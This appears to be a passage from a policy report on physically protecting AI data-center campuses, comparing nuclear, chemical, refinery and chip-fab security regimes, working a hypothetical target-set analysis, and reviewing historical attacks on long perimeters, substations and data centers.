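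The method for finding which parts of a nuclear plant need protection transfers most easily to an AI campus. *Reactor Safeguards System Assessment and Design* (Varnado, Ericson and colleagues, 1978), a Sandia study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains it. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a release of radiation to the failures that could cause it. They locate the places where someone could cause each failure, then look for the smallest group of places that guards must hold to make a release impossible. This analysis doesn't depend on who the attacker is, although the study's estimates of a site's performance cover only forcible attacks by outsiders. The owner of an AI campus can therefore start the analysis before anyone has agreed on a design basis threat (DBT).

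The legal regime is harder to transfer, because AI campuses have no equivalent of the NRC. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that data centers lack a federal designation as critical infrastructure, so no agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. Standards are being developed, but they won't be binding unless a law or a contract requires them. NIST scheduled talks at a July 2026 workshop on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's AI standards center.

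*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND comparison of US security regimes, reports that when the electricity industry relied on voluntary standards, some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005, Congress gave the industry's reliability body the power to penalize violations. Mitch and colleagues expect a government-enforced regime for AI developers to provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden. They could not determine which existing regime protects sites best because too little performance data is public.

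Protection should depend on the harm an attack could do, but a regulator may not know enough to set different levels for different sites. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, therefore recommend a single design basis threat (DBT) for all US nuclear sites that pose a catastrophic risk. They object that sites with identical nuclear material have different levels of security, and want the government to supply whatever protection a private owner cannot. The argument for a single standard applies well to theft of model weights, since a thief can choose the least protected copy, but less well to sabotage, because losing one campus may do far more harm than losing another.

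### Chemical plants: tiers instead of one attacker

In April 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) for high-risk chemical sites, including inland refineries that held enough of certain chemicals. The standards based each site's required protection on its risk and did not specify an attacker that every site had to defeat.

DHS placed each site in one of four tiers, with the strictest expectations in tier 1. DHS's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance Document* explains the 18 standards that every site had to address, from background checks to emergency plans. Each standard specifies a result and lets the owner choose the method. The perimeter standard, for example, requires the owner to secure and monitor the perimeter but does not require a fence. Congress barred DHS from rejecting a site's plan for lacking a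 particular measure.

*CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS) Deep Dive and Best Practices* (Spade, 2021) summarises what DHS expected in each tier. In the table, a theft site holds chemicals that someone could steal to make weapons, and a release site holds chemicals that could harm people nearby if they escaped or exploded.

| Tier | Detection at a theft site | Detection at a release site | Delay |
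|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | Very high likelihood of deterring or delaying an attack |
| 2 | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | High likelihood |
| 3 | Reasonable ability to detect and respond in real time | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | Some ability |
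| 4 | Some ability to detect and respond | High likelihood of detecting an attack early | Some ability |

None of these expectations includes a number. A tester at a nuclear plant can check whether a sensor detects 30 crossings out of 30, but a "high likelihood" could mean 80% or 99%. This flexibility allowed the same rules to cover a university laboratory and a refinery. Mitch and colleagues warn that it also lets owners spend too little, so an agency has to review each plan, and those reviews take a lot of skilled work.

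DHS gave owners attack scenarios to consider, including an assault team, a vehicle bomb and an attack from the water. It used the scenarios to compare risks between sites. The guidance states that they are not design basis threats (DBTs) and that a site need not be able to defend against each one. Response plans relied heavily on outside help. Spade advises owners to hold joint drills with local responders and prepare a kit for them with keys, a site plan and a radio.

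The guidance also recommends different perimeters for different kinds of harm. Release sites generally need security over a wide area, partly because an attacker may not have to enter the site. Owners of theft sites will often find it cheaper to concentrate on the buildings that hold the chemicals. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a university with dangerous chemicals in one laboratory may do better to control access to that building than to fence an open campus. On an AI campus, model weights resemble the chemicals at a theft site, while outdoor power and cooling equipment needs protection over a wider area.

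DHS treated tampering with chemicals separately from theft and release. The harm from tampering usually appears long afterwards, so the attacker is more likely to use deception than force, and DHS's guidance relies on background checks, access control and constant monitoring. Someone who secretly altered an AI model before its release would have the same reason to avoid notice.

### What remains after the lapse

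The chemical program ended because Congress let its legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House had voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program for DHS, can no longer inspect sites or make them carry out their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*.

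Three years later, owners still manage the risks themselves. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found that the number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. Owners can keep their fences and sensors without the program, but they can no longer have employees checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot search. CISA officials and companies told GAO that losing this check was the most significant problem since the program ended.

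Plants that load or unload ships follow separate rules under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which did not lapse. The Coast Guard approves their security plans and inspects the plants. Owners must hold a drill every three months and an exercise every year, and tighten security when the Coast Guard raises the national threat level. People who enter secure areas without an escort need a federal credential, which requires a check for links to terrorism. Like CFATS, these rules do not require private guards to defeat a specified armed team.

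Valuable computers alone would not bring an AI campus under either regime. CFATS gave DHS the power to list sites whose loss would damage the economy or national security, which would have suited AI campuses better than a list of dangerous chemicals. DHS had never used that power when it wrote its guidance.

### How API 780 ranks risks

The oil industry's own method, API 780, did not depend on the program. Its new edition is the American Petroleum Institute's *Security Risk Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2026). API 780 grew out of the *Security Vulnerability Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2003), which the institute wrote with a refiners' association.

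Analysts using API 780 describe the site and its important assets, assess who might attack them, and look for vulnerabilities. They then rate the risk each threat poses to each asset and decide which risks to reduce. *New Methodologies for Security Risk Assessment*, a study of the oil and gas industry, explains that an owner who did not rank threats would have to treat every one as the most severe and would waste a great deal of money.

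API 780 uses ratings, but sums of money make the logic easier to follow. The table ranks three threats to a hypothetical AI campus by expected annual loss, which is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss if it does.

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss if successful | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take cable from a storage yard | 2 | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
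| A contractor damages equipment in a hall | 1 in 50 | 50% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| An armed team attacks the campus | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $500 million | $450,000 |

The armed team ranks first by expected loss. If its chance of attacking were 1 in 5,000, its expected loss would be $90,000 and the contractor would rank first. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right, because no campus has existed for close to a thousand years.

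With a design basis threat (DBT), the owner has to estimate whether the site would stop an attack, but not how often one will happen. Someone still has to decide which attack belongs in the DBT. An owner could use a ranking like API 780's for common threats and a government DBT for rare attacks whose damage would extend far beyond the company.

### Chip fabs

Chip fabs are closer to AI campuses in that they protect expensive machines and secret information inside a few large buildings. Their sites can be just as big. The site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building in 2021, started with about 1,100 acres.

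Much of fab security aims to stop people with authorized access from taking secrets out. Companies limit phones and cameras, control who can enter each area and monitor who opens which files. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. One was a former employee who had moved to an equipment supplier. TSMC said its routine monitoring had found the unauthorized activity.

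Some fabs have outside auditors. European certification bodies publish minimum security requirements for sites that make chips used in products such as bank cards and passports, where a stolen or altered design could undermine many cards at once. In the United States, CFATS could apply to a fab because of the toxic gases it held, but the program covered security for the gases, not the chips.

There is little public evidence on fab security, particularly on armed attack. Mitch and colleagues did not include a regime for chip fabs in their comparison, and it is unclear whether any government has published a design basis threat for one. Fabs are a useful model for controlling insiders and protecting secrets, but this lack of evidence makes them a poor basis for deciding how many armed guards a campus needs.

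### Five tests of fit

The table compares the four kinds of site on the features that matter most for choosing a protection method. The last row describes the usual position in the United States.

| Test | Nuclear plant | Refinery | Chip fab | AI campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the vital targets compact? | Yes, mostly in one group of buildings | No, process units and tanks spread over the site | Mostly, in a few large buildings | Partly, in several halls and the plant that serves them |
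| What is the worst outcome? | A release of radiation | A fire, explosion or toxic cloud that reaches neighbours | Long loss of production, stolen secrets, toxic gas | Long loss of computing, stolen weights |
| Does a safe shutdown end the danger? | No, the fuel still needs cooling | Partly, because chemicals remain | Mostly for people, but unfinished chips may be lost | Mostly for people, but the computing stops |
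| How much plant is outdoors? | Switchyards and some support equipment | Most of it | Some power, gas and cooling equipment | Much of the power and cooling equipment |
| Who may use force? | Armed private guards, whom the rules require, and police | Guards under ordinary state law, and police | Guards under ordinary state law, and police | Guards under ordinary state law, and police |

A nuclear plant's compactness makes the nuclear method much easier to apply. Varnado and colleagues describe a typical plant whose main building has reinforced concrete walls 0.5 to 2 metres thick, designed to protect safety equipment from earthquakes. The plant therefore gets much of its ability to delay intruders from a structure it needs anyway. An AI campus has no such reason to put thick concrete around its data halls, and it cannot enclose cooling equipment that has to release heat.

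The worst outcomes differ even more. In 2025, 89 million people lived or worked near a US site with high-risk chemicals, according to GAO. The fire that destroyed an OVH data center in Strasbourg disrupted services for thousands of customers, according to CyberScoop, but did not endanger a region. The failure of an AI campus that runs hospital or defense systems could do more harm, unless those users could switch to another site. Kirkham and Kuperman note that sabotage of a reactor does damage in one region, whereas a terrorist could use a nuclear weapon anywhere. Stolen model weights can likewise do harm far from the campus.

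The nuclear comparison fits worst at shutdown. Just after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces about 6% of the heat it made at full power. A day later it produces about 0.4%, which is 12 MW for a large reactor that makes 3,000 MW of heat, so operators must keep cooling it. Computer chips stop producing heat almost at once when the power goes off. Nuclear guards have protected the public if they hold off attackers while operators shut the reactor down and keep it cool. At an AI campus, an attack that puts the halls out of service for six months may mean the guards have failed, even if they saved every chip.

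A fab is a better guide here because an interruption can be costly even when nobody is in danger. Western Digital estimated that a 13-minute power cut at a memory-chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, in June 2019 reduced its expected production by about 6 exabytes. An AI campus can limit such losses more easily because its software can save a training run's progress and restart from the last copy, which a fab cannot do with a half-finished wafer.

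Differences in the law on the use of force matter only if the owner's plan requires guards to fight. A refinery can work within ordinary state law if it expects guards to raise the alarm and the police to intervene. An AI campus with a nuclear-style design basis threat would need more armed guards and might need new legal authority for them.

### Target sets for a hypothetical campus

To use the nuclear method, the owner first has to define what loss is unacceptable. Suppose the owner can tolerate losing half the campus's computing, but not more than half for over 30 days. The campus has eight equal data halls, four cooling plants that each serve two halls, and two substations, either of which can supply the whole campus. One hall runs a secret model. Two vaults on the campus hold copies of its weights, and a third copy is in another city.

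| Function | What sabotage would have to disable | What a thief of the weights would need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Five of the eight halls | Access to the hall running the secret model |
| Cooling | Three of the four plants | Nothing |
| Power | Both substations | Nothing |
| Stored model weights | All three copies | Any one copy |

Each smallest combination that causes the loss is a target set. Combinations of halls and cooling plants count too, since losing two cooling plants and one hall that neither serves would stop five halls. Leaving aside the stored weights, the campus has 165 target sets:

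- 56 with five halls
- 80 with one cooling plant and three other halls
- 24 with two cooling plants and one other hall
- 4 with three cooling plants
- 1 with both substations

The owner can prevent all 165 by protecting seven of the 14 places: four halls, the two cooling plants that serve them and one substation. Half the computing would then survive even if saboteurs destroyed everything else. No smaller group would be enough, because every surviving hall needs both cooling and power.

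The answer changes with the loss the owner can accept.

| Largest acceptable loss of computing | Halls to protect | Cooling plants | Substations | Total, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A quarter | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

How much of a campus needs protection from sabotage depends on what the company uses the computers for as well as on what they cost. A company that serves customers from several sites might accept losing half a campus, but one that needs all eight halls for a single training run would have to protect nearly everything.

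Repairs can also shorten the list of places to protect. Varnado and colleagues look for places where controlling the damage could replace physical protection. If the owner could bring in temporary cooling within 30 days, losing a cooling plant would no longer cause the defined loss. The owner who accepts the loss of half the computing would then need to protect only five places instead of seven. This works only if the owner has tested the temporary cooling and has a firm claim on the equipment.

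For theft, every place with a copy of the weights is a target set on its own. The owner has to protect the hall that runs the model, both vaults, and the copy in the other city. The cooling plants and substations do not matter to a thief. If all eight halls ran the secret model, the number of places to protect on the campus would rise from three to ten.

Theft and sabotage therefore call for different inner perimeters. If the four halls and two cooling plants stand together in a compound of 600 m by 400 m, the sabotage perimeter needs 2 km of fence around them, plus 600 m around a substation 150 m square. The total of 2.6 km is about a third of the 8 km around a square 1,000-acre campus. The theft perimeter could be the walls of a single hall of 200 m by 100 m, which total 600 m, if both vaults were inside it. Its doors would need controls on what people take out, while the sabotage perimeter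 mainly has to stop people from getting in.

It would make sense to include the hall with the secret model among the four protected against sabotage. The theft perimeter would then sit inside the sabotage perimeter, and the same responders could cover both. The owner could then use cheaper sensors along the outer fence.

A real campus would have many more target sets, because a full analysis includes the connections between buildings, the control systems and the staff who run them. Varnado and colleagues warned that their analysis took considerable expertise and time. An owner should keep the list of target sets secret, since it would be as useful to an attacker as to the guards.

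### Starting from losses

Another way to begin is with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT for preventing accidents in complex systems. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, who works at a consultancy, apply it in slides that MIT published in March 2026. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts list the losses they cannot accept, map who or what controls each process, look for commands that could lead to a loss, and then write constraints on the design.

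On an AI campus, one constraint might be that cooling must never stop while a hall is running at full power. This applies whether a saboteur, an operator's mistake or a software fault stops the cooling, so the owner can work on it without knowing which is most likely.

Comer and Young started with a generic data center and repeatedly removed every step and feature it did not need. The unusual design that resulted would run intermittently, tolerate delays, use fixed software and specially built equipment, and have no networking. Few physical items would come in, and few people would work on site. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center can improve security only so much.

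Target-set analysis also starts from a loss, but it usually takes the plant's functions as given and asks which parts of the plant to guard. Comer and Young are more willing to change the functions. Even before anyone buys a sensor, a data center with few staff and deliveries has fewer people to search at the gate, and its guards can more easily notice someone who does not belong.

The slides are weak evidence that the method produces safer sites. They quote a favorable comment from an executive and report that agreement on strategy can take two days instead of two months, but they include no test of a finished design. The process also needs subject experts and a skilled facilitator. The resulting design, like the inference data centers that RAND proposes, would not suit most customers or large training runs. The owner would still need a DBT, or something like it, to decide how many guards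 are enough.

### Reactors beside data centers

Some AI campuses will have a nuclear plant next door. In 2024, Amazon bought a data-center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from Idaho National Laboratory, covers several ways to connect a reactor to a data center. The reactor can supply electricity, and its heat can drive chillers that cool the computers.

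Nuclear security rules would apply to a reactor on an AI campus, but not automatically to the data halls beside it. The small reactor site in Sandia's sensor studies is 400 m on each side, or about 40 acres. It would take up 4% of a 1,000-acre campus, and its 1.6 km boundary would be a fifth as long as the fence around the whole property. The other 96% of the land could have ordinary commercial security.

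The campus could not count on the reactor's guards to respond to its intrusions. Under current rules, a plant's armed responders must be available inside its protected area at all times and may not take on duties that interfere with defending it. An intruder at a data hall could be a diversion, so the responders would have good reason to stay where they were. To keep four armed responders of its own on duty at all hours, the campus would need about 20 more people.

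Guards' legal powers may also stop at the reactor's fence, a limit Wyoming legislators discussed for TerraPower's guards. A guard who crossed the road to help at a data hall could then lose legal protection. The reactor's background checks would cover people with unescorted access to the reactor, but not every technician in the data halls.

If operators shut the reactor down safely during an attack, they would prevent a radiation release, as the NRC requires, but the campus would lose its electricity, and possibly its cooling, unless it had another supply. The campus owner therefore needs a second analysis that treats the loss of computing as a failure and includes the reactor in the target sets.

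The two owners would also have to plan security together. Thousands of construction workers on the data-center side could make it harder for the reactor's guards to recognise suspicious activity nearby, and a lockdown at the reactor could prevent technicians from reaching shared equipment. In a joint plan, the owners would need to agree on who assesses an alarm on their shared boundary, who responds, and who may order a shutdown.

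The NRC's June 2026 proposal could change this arrangement because it would exempt some reactors from most of the physical security rules. A campus could then have a reactor on its land but no nuclear guard force, even though losing that reactor would stop its computers.

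## Which attackers have long perimeters stopped?

Real attacks are a harder test of a site than models and exercises, but few public cases involve AI campuses. Most come from airports, military bases, oil and gas plants, and substations. The data centers that drones hit in 2026 mostly ran ordinary cloud services.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Nobody can calculate from the public record how often long perimeters stop attackers, because successful attacks become public much more often than failed ones. A thief who sees a patrol and drives on leaves no trace. Police may keep a foiled plot secret for years, and a company that catches someone at its fence has little reason to announce it.

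Suppose attackers try 100 times to damage a group of sites and the defenses stop 95 of the attempts. If every successful attack becomes public but only one in 20 failed attempts does, the public hears of five successes and about five failures, and the defenses appear to stop about half of all attacks. At the same disclosure rates, defenses that stopped half of all attacks would appear to stop about one in 20.

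A short history without attacks is also weak evidence, because it barely distinguishes between low attack rates, even when they differ tenfold. If 20 large AI campuses had each operated for three years, the record would cover 60 campus-years. The chance of no armed assaults in that time would be 55% if the true rate were one in 100 campus-years, and 94% if it were one in 1,000.

Individual cases are still useful, because they show how far intruders got, who noticed them and how long help took to arrive.

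### Thieves and trespassers

Thieves already steal goods meant for data centers. *Thieves Are Now Targeting AI Data Center Construction Sites* (Prada, 2026) reports that investigators near Chicago recovered two stolen trailers, one carrying $300,000 of copper wire from Alabama and the other $1 million of equipment from Florida. Despite the article's title, these were cargo thefts, with no sign that anyone had crossed a campus fence. An owner with this problem needs delivery tracking and haulier checks more than a better perimeter.

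Thieves can get into fenced sites even when the owners are on alert. In August 2014, thieves entered the Metcalf electricity substation near San Jose, California, and took nearly $40,000 of construction equipment. The owner, the utility PG&E, was strengthening security there because gunmen had attacked the substation a year earlier.

US airports are one of the few sources of breach counts for long fences. In 2015 the Associated Press counted at least 268 perimeter breaches since 2004 at 31 airports, which together handled about three-quarters of the country's airline passengers. In at least 44 cases the intruder reached a runway, a taxiway or the area where aircraft park, and seven intruders got onto jets. Airport officials said none of the breaches was part of a terrorist plot.

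That is about one known breach every 15 months at each airport. The true rate is higher, because some airports, including New York's, refused to release their figures and nobody can count undetected intruders. But judging by the known rate, the earlier example of one intruder a month on an 8 km fence may be too pessimistic for a site with little to attract people. At the airports' rate, with the same sensors and nuisance alarms, only about one alarm in 41,000 would be real, instead of one in 2,700.

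Intruders have climbed the fences of large airports and reached the airfield unnoticed. In April 2014 a 15-year-old boy climbed the fence at San Jose's airport, which covers about 1,050 acres, and spent roughly seven hours on the grounds. The authorities learned of the breach only after he had flown to Hawaii in the wheel well of a jet. In August 2012 a man whose jet ski had broken down climbed the fence at John F. Kennedy airport in New York and crossed two runways before a worker noticed him. The airport had a $100 million intrusion detection system and covers more than 4,900 acres. A square of that area would need almost 18 km of fence.

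Neither case can be used to estimate the probability of detection, because reporters had no reason to write about people the sensors caught at once. But both show that an expensive system can miss someone who isn't trying to hide. The federal government also knows less about these fences than it could. GAO found in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration and the FBI had jointly assessed vulnerabilities at only 81 of about 437 commercial airports over seven years.

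For an AI campus, the airport record mostly supports the commercial view of this kind of intruder. Trespassers will occasionally get in, and most will do little harm. A confused person in a campus car park is less of a danger than one on a runway.

### Protesters

On June 20, 2025, two members of the protest group Palestine Action entered RAF Brize Norton, the Royal Air Force's largest base. They sprayed paint into the engines of two Voyager refueling aircraft and left before anyone stopped them. Prosecutors put the damage at about £7 million. The base's runway is just over 3 km long, so a fence around it must be more than 6 km long, within the range of the AI campuses described earlier.

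The group published a video of the break-in the same day. Police arrested suspects within about a week, and prosecutors eventually charged five people. Recordings and police work may have helped identify those responsible, but too late to protect the aircraft.

John Healey, the defence secretary, ordered a review of security across Britain's military bases. Such reviews are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors failed to raise an alarm, an operator misjudged one, or the guards were too far away. Each fault would need a different remedy, and only the first would justify spending more on sensors.

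Protesters have also entered nuclear sites, including Y-12. In October 2017 Greenpeace activists crossed the outer boundary of the Cattenom nuclear plant in France and set off fireworks on the grounds. The operator, EDF, said police intercepted them before they reached the nuclear zone. At Brize Norton, by contrast, the protesters reached the aircraft.

A large crowd, unlike a few activists, does not need to avoid the guards. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), an analysis from a security research group, reports that demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. It was not an AI data center, and the fire came during wider unrest over corruption and unemployment. A handful of guards could not have held back such a crowd, and the police may be busy elsewhere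 during a national crisis.

Protesters' successes are easier to count than thieves' because they are publicized, but most failed attempts are not publicly known. The public cases show only that small groups of determined, unarmed people can cross long fences at guarded sites. How much damage they do depends on their intent and on whether valuable equipment is behind another barrier. A campus with outdoor transformers and cooling plant has the same reason as an air base to put a second ring of detection around that equipment.

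### Lone attackers and insiders

The violence linked to AI and data centers in April 2026 targeted people and did not test a long perimeter. On April 6 someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a local data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Days later a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect then allegedly tried to break into the company's San Francisco headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

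The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that physical sabotage of data centers was the online threat its researchers saw most often. Local officials also faced abusive campaigns, and some of the most threatening language appeared around local decisions on new construction. A councillor may live a few kilometres from a planned campus and have no guards.

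The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage offers an explanation in the journal *CTC Sentinel*. As the Soufan Center summarises it, AI systems spread decisions so widely that people often cannot identify anyone responsible for a harm, so some may turn their anger on a person or place they can identify. As prominent executives improve their security, attackers may choose less protected targets, such as local officials.

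The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that if a campus's main site becomes harder to attack, the threat may move to the power supplies, contractors and transport routes that serve it. A stronger fence could then protect the data halls without making the company's computing much safer.

This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it so far. The *CTC Sentinel* article describes its framework as theoretical and does not predict how often such violence will happen. The Counter Extremism Project notes that the hundreds of threatening posts are a small part of the online discussion. It wants analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, because most opposition to data centers is lawful. Cameras at the fence can help by recording someone who returns to the same place several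 times, provided staff do not treat every demonstrator as a suspect.

Such a warning is useful only if organisations share it. Bloomberg Government reported that the FBI had increased its contact with data-center operators about physical and digital threats. An operator that learns of a threat against a councillor, or a utility that notices someone watching its equipment, may have the only early sign of an attack on the campus.

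An employee who acts alone can do more damage than an outsider. In April 2026 a warehouse worker allegedly set fire to a 1.2-million-square-foot distribution center in Ontario, California. The building was as large as the three Fairwater buildings combined. The fire took 175 firefighters to control and caused an estimated $500 million in damage. According to prosecutors, the worker's grievance was about pay, not AI.

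A nuclear plant with armed guards has also suffered this kind of loss. In August 2014, someone with access to the Doel plant in Belgium sabotaged the turbine of its fourth reactor. The reactor shut down safely and released no radiation, but it stayed offline for more than four months, until December. Investigators did not identify the culprit.

The public evidence therefore shows almost nothing about how well a long fence stops a lone outsider from reaching an AI campus. It better supports protecting staff and officials away from the site and limiting the damage one authorized person can do inside it.

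### Small armed teams

Four well-documented attacks show armed teams at large sites. They are too few, and too different from one another, to give a rate.

| Site | Attackers | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq oil plant, Saudi Arabia, 2006 | A team with vehicle bombs | Guards at the outer gate opened fire | Two guards died; the plant kept running |
| Camp Bastion, Afghanistan, 2012 | 15 | Troops already on the base fought for hours, killed 14 and captured one | Two US Marines died; the attackers destroyed six jets |
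| In Amenas gas plant, Algeria, 2013 | 32 | The Algerian army ended a four-day siege | 40 hostages and workers died; production stopped |
| Brussels Airport, Belgium, 2013 | Eight | Police did not arrive in time | The robbers took about $50 million of diamonds |

The attack on Abqaiq, a plant that processes much of Saudi Arabia's oil, is the clearest public case of a defended boundary stopping an armed team. The guards confronted the attackers in time because armed guards were already standing at the gate the attackers used. The attack is good evidence for armed guards and vehicle barriers at entrances, but much weaker evidence about the kilometres of fence between them.

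The perimeter of Camp Bastion and the adjoining bases was well over 30 km long, more than twice the estimate for Hyperion. Thousands of trained troops were inside it, but guards were staffing only 11 of the base's 24 watchtowers on the night of the attack. The attackers crossed the perimeter undetected and reached the aircraft. The defenders had a high probability of neutralization and won the fight, but they interrupted the attack too late to prevent the loss of equipment worth about $200 million.

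At Brussels Airport, which covers about 3,000 acres, the robbers got through the fence, took the diamonds from an aircraft preparing to leave, and drove away. The robbery lasted about five minutes. By the earlier calculation, responders who take five minutes on average need about nine minutes of remaining delay for a 90% chance of arriving before the attackers finish. An immediate alarm at the fence would not have been enough unless the police were already close or something else had slowed the robbers.

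The In Amenas attack is the best documented of the four. Statoil, now Equinor, ran the plant with BP and Algeria's state oil company, Sonatrach, and published an inquiry in September 2013. The living quarters and the processing plant were about 3 km apart in the desert, and some 800 people were on site. The three companies relied on the Algerian military to protect the area around both facilities.

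Statoil's inquiry found that the military neither detected the attackers nor prevented them from reaching the site. The site's own measures could not withstand or delay an attack of that size. A guard raised the alarm, which gave some workers time to hide. The army surrounded the site and attacked the hostage-takers on the second day, but did not regain full control until the fourth. Limited production resumed within about six weeks, but one of the plant's three processing units stayed out of service until 2016.

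The inquiry concluded that the companies could not have prevented the attack, but it questioned how heavily they had relied on the army. Many of its 19 recommendations concerned the companies' own ability to manage security. These findings support the objection to depending on outside responders, but they don't show that every AI campus needs its own army, because this attack was unusually large and well placed. There were four times as many attackers as in the largest team in Sandia's reactor studies, and they struck near the Libyan border, where armed groups could move heavy weapons.

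An AI campus in the United States would more plausibly face a smaller team with less firepower. Against such a team, the four cases support keeping defenders on site and slowing attackers close to the targets. They give no reason to expect an ordinary fence to hold back armed people for long.

### Attacks from outside the fence

The gunmen who attacked the Metcalf substation on April 16, 2013 never crossed its fence. They began shooting at about 1:31 a.m., and the site's motion sensors sent PG&E an alarm six minutes later. The shooting stopped at 1:50. Sheriff's officers arrived at 1:51, 14 minutes after the alarm, but they could not get through the locked gate, saw nothing suspicious, and left.

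The attack damaged 17 large transformers and cost PG&E about $15 million. Repairs took 27 days, and the case remains unsolved. The shooting continued for 13 minutes after the alarm, so officers might have arrived before it ended if they had responded one or two minutes faster. That would not have saved most of the transformers, and officers without a description of the attack might have driven into gunfire.

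Better fence sensors would have had little effect because they are meant to detect people crossing the fence. PG&E avoided a major blackout because grid operators rerouted power. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. The difference in harm was largely due to the grid's spare capacity rather than the strength of a perimeter.

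Metcalf also led US federal regulators to approve a standard in November 2014 that requires owners of the substations most critical to the grid to assess physical threats, write a security plan and have an outside party review both. Owners choose the security measures themselves. The standard would not necessarily cover a substation that serves only an AI campus.

In March 2024 arsonists damaged the power supply to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, at a point outside its site of about 740 acres. Production stopped for about a week, and Tesla put its losses in the hundreds of millions of euros. A far-left group claimed responsibility. The factory's buildings were undamaged, and guards along its fence could not have intervened.

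Bloomberg Government reports that some data-center owners are choosing to build their own substations. This gives them control over more of the supply, but the power lines that feed the site still cross other people's land. Attacks on the power supply support the case of critics who doubt the value of the outer fence. They are weaker evidence for spending the whole budget on hardened rooms, which need the same power. A second supply route and quick repairs address the loss of power directly.

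### State operatives

Covert attacks by states are the hardest to count, since a well-executed one may look like an accident or an ordinary crime. Most publicly known cases involve hired amateurs. In March 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner group burned a warehouse in east London that held goods bound for Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. The fire caused about £1 million in damage, and a British court later jailed the organiser for 17 years.

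CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) describes reports of a similar case, an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18, 2026. Russia allegedly commissioned it. CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, thinks the target was more likely Starlink equipment than the data center.

These hired arsonists had a government's backing but not the skills one might expect of its own team. Ordinary detection and police work can be useful against them. No public evidence shows how a long perimeter would perform against trained operatives, so an owner who expects a more capable team should not be reassured by the arson cases. The Gladstone estimate that an attack would cost $20,000 to $30,000 is a judgment by specialists, not a record of an actual attack.

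### Military strikes

Guards and gates stopped vehicle bombs at Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant in 2006, but they could not stop the drones and missiles that hit the same plant in September 2019. The 2019 attack cut Saudi production by about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the country's output, and recovery took weeks. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

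Data centers are now regular targets in war. CEOBS cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026, and says more have followed. In Bloomberg Government, Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, said data centers could do little to protect themselves against a bomb from a fighter jet.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third facility in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down, so shooting down a drone may not protect a large building. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

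The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) covers the next six months. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that one can fail without stopping the others. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline.

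In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two Emirates zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

The company's spare capacity in the same region was not enough, because the damage in Bahrain reached several zones. Copies in another country protected the customers who had them. This supports the case for recovery over more guards, but the backup has to be outside the area that one enemy can attack, which is a stricter condition than operators usually mention. If a campus is in a war zone, a second building a few kilometres away may be lost along with the first.

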